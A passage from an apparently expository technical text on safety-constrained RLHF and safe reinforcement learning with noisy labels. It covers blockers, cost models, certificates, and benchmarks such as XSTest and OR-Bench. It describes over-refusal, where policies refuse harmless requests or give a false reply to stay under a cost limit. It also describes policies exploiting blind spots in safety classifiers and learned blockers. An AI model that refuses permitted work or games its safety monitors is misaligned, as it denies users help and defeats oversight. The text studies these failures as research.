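| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The table gives the probability that the user receives an unsafe reply, assuming the classifier's misses are independent. If the 20 candidates are rewordings of one idea, the classifier tends to catch all of them or none, and the probability can fall to 5%. But training repeats the search many times. Once an unsafe reply gets through and earns a high reward, the policy produces replies like it more often.

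Blind spots that raters share make this worse. In the dosage example, raters flag 97.5% of ordinary hazards but only 10% of the dangerous dosage replies, and a cost model trained on their labels learns those rates as costs. Constrained training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. With λ = 5, an ordinary hazard loses 4.9 points of reward and a dosage reply only 0.5. If users rate confident medical advice one point above a cautious answer, training removes the ordinary hazards and keeps the dosage replies.

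Suppose training cuts the ordinary hazards among 10,000 outputs from 400 to 20 and doubles the dosage replies from 100 to 200. The outputs now contain 220 hazards, of which the raters catch about 40. Their miss rate has risen from 20% to 82%, although none of them has become less careful. The prevalence correction, which was exact before training, now estimates 45 hazards instead of the actual 220.

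A miss rate therefore applies only to the policy whose outputs the team measured. Safe RLHF collects new labels in each round, which can correct a classifier's errors on kinds of replies it has not seen before. If the raters keep making the same mistake, the new labels will contain it too, so experts also need to check outputs from the trained policy.

### A learned blocker in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of a learned safety classifier against a policy in training. The paper defines a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

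For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these interventions and then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. To avoid misses, the researchers set the Blocker's threshold low. They suggest starting with a threshold low enough to cause many false alarms, then raising it until the agent can learn the game.

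In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but the agent still found situations that the Blocker misclassified. Saunders and colleagues attribute the difference to the hazards, which were simple to recognise in the first two games and more varied in Road Runner.

Saunders and colleagues had checked the Blocker on held-out frames from the period of human oversight, when the agent still played poorly. An agent that plays better reaches different situations, so the Blocker's accuracy on those frames was a poor predictor of its later accuracy. They suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent changes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining danger came from human mistakes and how much from the network.

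Some classifiers still work when a policy is optimised against them. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In all three games, however, agents that were heavily penalised but not blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the zone stopped seeing examples of it, forgot the penalty, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. A cost constraint that acts only during training has the same weakness, since the policy itself has to retain what it learned to avoid.

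### Safe replies that pay for unsafe ones

A policy can also exploit the constraint even when the cost model scores replies correctly, because very safe replies can offset unsafe ones in the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

Peng and colleagues tested how much this matters on a language model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its replies had positive costs. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer. They then replaced every negative cost with zero, so that safe replies could not offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe replies fell. They identified unsafe replies by the cost model's scores, so the count excludes hazards that the cost model missed.

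This change also removes some protection against false alarms. Under an average limit, the negative scores of other harmless replies can offset a harmless reply's mistaken score of +1. Under the stricter rule nothing offsets that score, so the policy must stop giving the reply to meet a limit of zero.

### When useful behaviour can't meet the limit

The same difficulty arises when a team uses raters' noisy probabilities as the cost, since a false-alarm rate of 2% gives even a perfectly safe policy an average of 0.02, above a limit of 0.01. What training does next depends on how it adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. The usual rule is

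new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (average cost − limit))

With a step size of 10, each update adds 10 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.1 to the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising until the average learned cost falls to the limit.

Suppose a useful answer earns a reward of 1, a refusal earns 0, and raters never flag refusals. Once λ passes 50, after about 500 updates, the penalty on a useful answer exceeds its reward, and the policy starts to refuse. It meets the limit when it refuses half of all requests. But the policy's true hazard rate was zero from the start, so the refusals prevent no harm.

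The damage from label errors can fall on one subject. If medical questions make up a tenth of requests, raters flag 20% of them, and no other subject produces false alarms, the policy can meet the limit by refusing half of the medical questions and answering everything else. The overall refusal rate would be only 5%.

If raters also wrongly flag 2% of refusals, no policy can meet the limit, and λ rises for as long as training continues. At λ = 1,000, a difference of 0.001 in learned cost counts as much as one point of reward. Small errors in the cost model then determine what the policy does. A chatbot might settle on whichever stock phrase has the lowest learned cost, and a robot might stop moving.

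Converting the limit to the noisy scale corrects for class-conditional noise. A true hazard rate of 1% corresponds to an average learned cost of 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.01 = 0.0278, which a safe and useful policy can meet. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1% instead of 2%, this limit permits a true hazard rate of about 2.3% instead of the intended 1%.

In CS-RLHF, Pandit and colleagues replace the rising multiplier with a fixed λ. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and zero below the limit. In the example with unflagged refusals, a λ of 20 would leave the policy answering every request, because a useful answer earns a reward of 1 and refusing would reduce the penalty by only 0.4. A λ of 100 would again make the policy refuse half of the requests.

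Pandit and colleagues' theorem supports using the larger penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, a λ of at least R/ε keeps the excess cost of the best policy at or below ε if some policy can meet the limit. With rewards of up to 1, for example, a λ of 1,000 keeps the excess at or below 0.001. In practice, they chose a moderate value by experiment, which reduces the risk of over-restriction but gives up the exact guarantee. The theorem also applies only to the learned cost, so it does not cover hazards that the cost model misses.

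### One-sided errors in labels for whole segments

Some methods allow false alarms in exchange for a guarantee against misses. In Chirra and colleagues' RLSF method, a segment of behaviour counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, so unsafe states never appear in segments labelled safe, but harmless states can appear in segments with either label.

RLSF classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. This rule catches every unsafe state but may also flag harmless states that often occur near unsafe ones. The learned cost of any policy is therefore at least as high as its true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the same limit on the true cost.

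The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes, that the feedback covers every state and action, and that the classifier learns the frequencies exactly. The first assumption is stronger than necessary, because the method can tolerate occasional random misses. If an evaluator overlooks an unsafe state in 20 of the 100 segments that contain it, the state still appears in more segments labeled unsafe than labeled safe. But if the evaluator usually overlooks that state, say in 90 of the 100 segments, RLSF classifies it as safe and the guarantee fails.

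The experiments, in which a script supplied perfect feedback, showed excess caution. In the Car Circle task, where the evaluator judged whole episodes, RLSF earned an average return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run of a standard method that knew the true cost. Its violation rate was slightly lower, at 0.54% against 0.84%. In Point Circle, however, RLSF earned less and violated the constraint more often, at 1.9% against 0.4%. The theoretical upper bound does not fully hold for a neural network and an approximate training algorithm.

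The excess caution disappears when each label covers a single step. Chirra and colleagues had to use single-step labels in their driving tasks because the untrained policy drove so badly that nearly every longer segment would have been unsafe. They also tried loosening the cost limit by a constant, which improved performance in Car Circle. The guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, and a team can't measure the overestimate without knowing the true cost.

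### Acting only where every hypothesis agrees

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents a stricter method, SABRE, which aims to avoid every unsafe action, even during training. The method starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and discards any that contradict a label. The agent takes an action only if all the remaining rules class it as safe. Between episodes, it requests labels for situations it has seen where those rules disagree. SABRE must also start with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still.

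Bennett and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way never takes an unsafe action and, with high probability, learns a nearly optimal safe policy. The proof requires that the true rule is among the candidates and that every label is correct. A single wrong label contradicts the true rule, which causes SABRE to discard the true rule.

Suppose a cleaning robot's candidate rules all have the form "vacuuming an object wider than k millimetres is unsafe", and the true k is 5. If the owner carelessly labels a 12-millimetre earring safe to vacuum, only rules with k of at least 12 remain. They all class an 8-millimetre ring as safe, so the robot vacuums it up without asking, since it requests labels only where the remaining rules disagree. A false alarm has a milder effect. If the owner labels a 3-millimetre crumb unsafe, the robot will permanently leave crumbs 3 to 5 millimetres wide on the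 floor.

Two labels can also contradict each other. If the owner labels the earring safe and the ring unsafe in the same batch, no rule fits both. Read literally, SABRE's definition would then allow every policy, since no rule is left to exclude any. A practical version would have to detect this case and keep rules that contradict a few labels. Because it would keep more rules, the robot would find fewer actions that all of them allow.

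### Taking the upper end of an ensemble

Engineers can approximate the same caution with an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same task. If four networks score an action 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, their average is 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, using the average would allow the action, but using the highest score would block it. A less extreme choice is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average.

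Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained four networks to imitate human decisions to block a robot. Their system, MBHI, predicts several steps ahead and estimates the danger at each step. It averages the estimates over the networks but takes the maximum over the steps, so it is cautious about future danger but not about disagreement between networks. MBHI had fewer catastrophes in simulated tasks than the method of Saunders and colleagues. Both systems used the same blocker in that comparison, so the result supports looking ahead but doesn't test the value of an ensemble.

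An upper bound helps most when the policy reaches unfamiliar situations, where networks with too little data tend to disagree. It does little about label errors that the networks share. All four would learn a score of about 0.10 for the dosage replies, and their agreement would make that score look reliable. The bound also raises the scores of harmless replies. If those scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, adding two standard deviations raises them to 0.03, even further above a limit of 0.01.

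### A safety test that uses the learned cost

A team can also train a policy first and then test whether it meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents one such method, HC-RLHF, which divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin for chance. HC-RLHF then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost of the policy's replies to the test prompts. If the bound is above the limit, it returns no policy.

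The researchers set the permitted probability of returning an unsafe policy at 10%. In 30 trials with a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, there were no failures. This is fairly good evidence for the 10% bound, because a method with a 10% failure rate would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show the test rejecting an unsafe policy.

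In another experiment, they trained one Llama3.2-3B policy with each method at each of five cost limits. The HC-RLHF policies met all five limits, while the Safe RLHF policies did not meet the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, not human verdicts. The test prompts are new, but the same cost model scores the replies in training and in the test. If the policy has learned to give dosage advice that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, the test will repeat the error. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of the scores, and a different zero point could turn a pass into a failure. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers have good reason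 to write prompts that don't.

### A certificate that survives flipped labels

Haroon and Fleming's method also tests on held-out data, but it uses labels there instead of a model's scores. In Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, the policy learns only from recorded behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. A labeller compares short clips and picks the safer one, and a network learns a safety score for each state from these comparisons.
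2. The average score over a recorded run becomes the score of the whole run.
3. The labeller judges 200 randomly chosen runs as over or under the cost budget, and a statistical test uses these labels to choose the minimum score for keeping a run.
4. A policy learns to imitate the runs that remain.

The certificate bounds the unsafe share of the selected runs. The main experiments set this bound at 25% and allowed a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. The test starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the evidence is no longer strong enough. If the strictest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate and keeps a cautious selection.

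The resulting policies kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of 15 simulated robot tasks. The method certified only four, partly because it counts a run that barely exceeds the budget as fully unsafe. Haroon and Fleming also redrew the calibration runs 2,000 times in each of many settings. At most 7.8% of draws in any setting produced false certificates, below the permitted 10%.

That 10% is a share of all draws, not the probability that a particular certificate is false. On the Ant task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of them were false. A certificate can be trusted only on a task where the method would issue one fairly often, and the 200 labels can also be used to estimate how often it would.

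Haroon and Fleming then flipped up to 30% of the comparison labels. The scores became slightly worse at separating safe runs from unsafe ones, but the method never issued a false certificate. The comparisons affect only the order of the runs. If a bad order lets more unsafe runs into the selection, more of the calibration runs in that selection are labeled "over budget", and the test is less likely to issue a certificate.

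This protection depends on the 200 calibration labels being correct. In these experiments, they came from the benchmark's own cost function. If a rater with the running example's error rates had supplied them, a selection in which 29% of the runs were unsafe would appear to contain slightly less than 25%. A hazard that raters consistently miss would do more damage, because the same raters would probably miss it in the comparisons too. The scores would then favour the same unsafe runs that the calibration labels mark as safe.

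The certificate also covers only the training data, not the policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also counted how many test episodes went over budget. Across all 15 tasks, the probability of an episode doing so was at most 22%, with 90% confidence, compared with 63% for policies that imitated every recorded run. A policy can therefore keep its average cost within the budget and still exceed it in a substantial share of episodes.

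### Measuring over-restriction

None of these guarantees requires the policy to be useful. A chatbot that refuses everything would satisfy most safety constraints, so a team also has to measure how often its policy refuses harmless requests. Ordinary traffic is a poor test because few models refuse simple requests, such as one for a bread recipe, so benchmarks use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

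XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful ones that look similar at first. A tester counts refusals in both groups, because a model that complied with everything would score perfectly on the harmless requests alone. On the 250 harmless requests, a measured refusal rate of 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

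OR-Bench, also from 2024, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound alarming, and included a smaller set of harmful requests as a check. Language models also judged whether the rewritten requests were harmless, so errors the models share could remain in the benchmark. If one of these requests is in fact dangerous, the benchmark counts a correct refusal as over-restriction.

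Refusal rates also vary with how a tester presents a request, as the blank-image experiment showed, so a single score measures a model's refusal rate under only one set of conditions.

Pandit and colleagues trained the CS-RLHF cost model to class any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe, and they used XSTest to check it. They report about 92% agreement with human judgments on their own data. That figure appears to be the share of the model's "safe" verdicts that experts confirmed, which was 714 of 786 for replies from a Safe RLHF policy and 842 of 898 for replies from their own policy. Experts therefore judged between 6% and 9% of the replies that the cost model passed to be unsafe.

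By the same measure, the older Safe RLHF cost model did equally well, with 91.5% and 94.3%. The two models differ in how many harmless replies they recognise. In the first set, experts considered at least 714 replies safe, but the older model classed only 86 of them as safe, a false-alarm rate of at least 88%. Pandit and colleagues do not report how experts judged the replies that the new model classed as unsafe, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

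On XSTest, they gave each cost model the replies of two policies and scored its verdicts. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Replies from Safe RLHF | Replies from CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| CS-RLHF cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Human experts | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Pandit and colleagues attribute the older model's low scores to its sensitivity to alarming words. But it also did badly on the harmful requests. By its labels, the Safe RLHF policy made only 14 correct refusals, whereas human experts counted 179. The model probably classed the refusals themselves as unsafe, perhaps because they repeated words from the request. If a refusal counts as correct only when the cost model classes it as safe, a cost model that classed everything as safe could also score well, so the test would be much better at revealing false alarms than missed hazards.

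XSTest also can't show whether the labelling rule is too strict. Its harmless requests are harmless whoever asks them, so a good classifier can label the answers safe even under a rule that ignores the user's intent. A nurse's question about lethal doses is different, because the answer could help a poisoner. Under CS-RLHF's rule, the correct label for that answer is "unsafe", so a refusal would not count as an error. To measure how much help these users lose, a team would need requests from nurses, novelists and security researchers, labelled by people who understand why they ask.

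Human judges compared the CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF policies on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half, they preferred CS-RLHF in 59% of cases for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, so the stricter rule did not make the policy less helpful overall than Safe RLHF. The CS-RLHF cost model, which had also been used to train the CS-RLHF policy, scored replies to 120 prompts designed to get past safety training. It rated 106 of the CS-RLHF replies as safe and only 22 of the Safe RLHF replies, a much larger gap than the human judges found.

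When asked to describe how to launder money through a business, the policy replied that this is impossible because it is illegal. Pandit and colleagues count this reply as safe. It gives a criminal no help, but it is false and would mislead an accountant who wanted to recognise the crime. A count of refusals might not include it.
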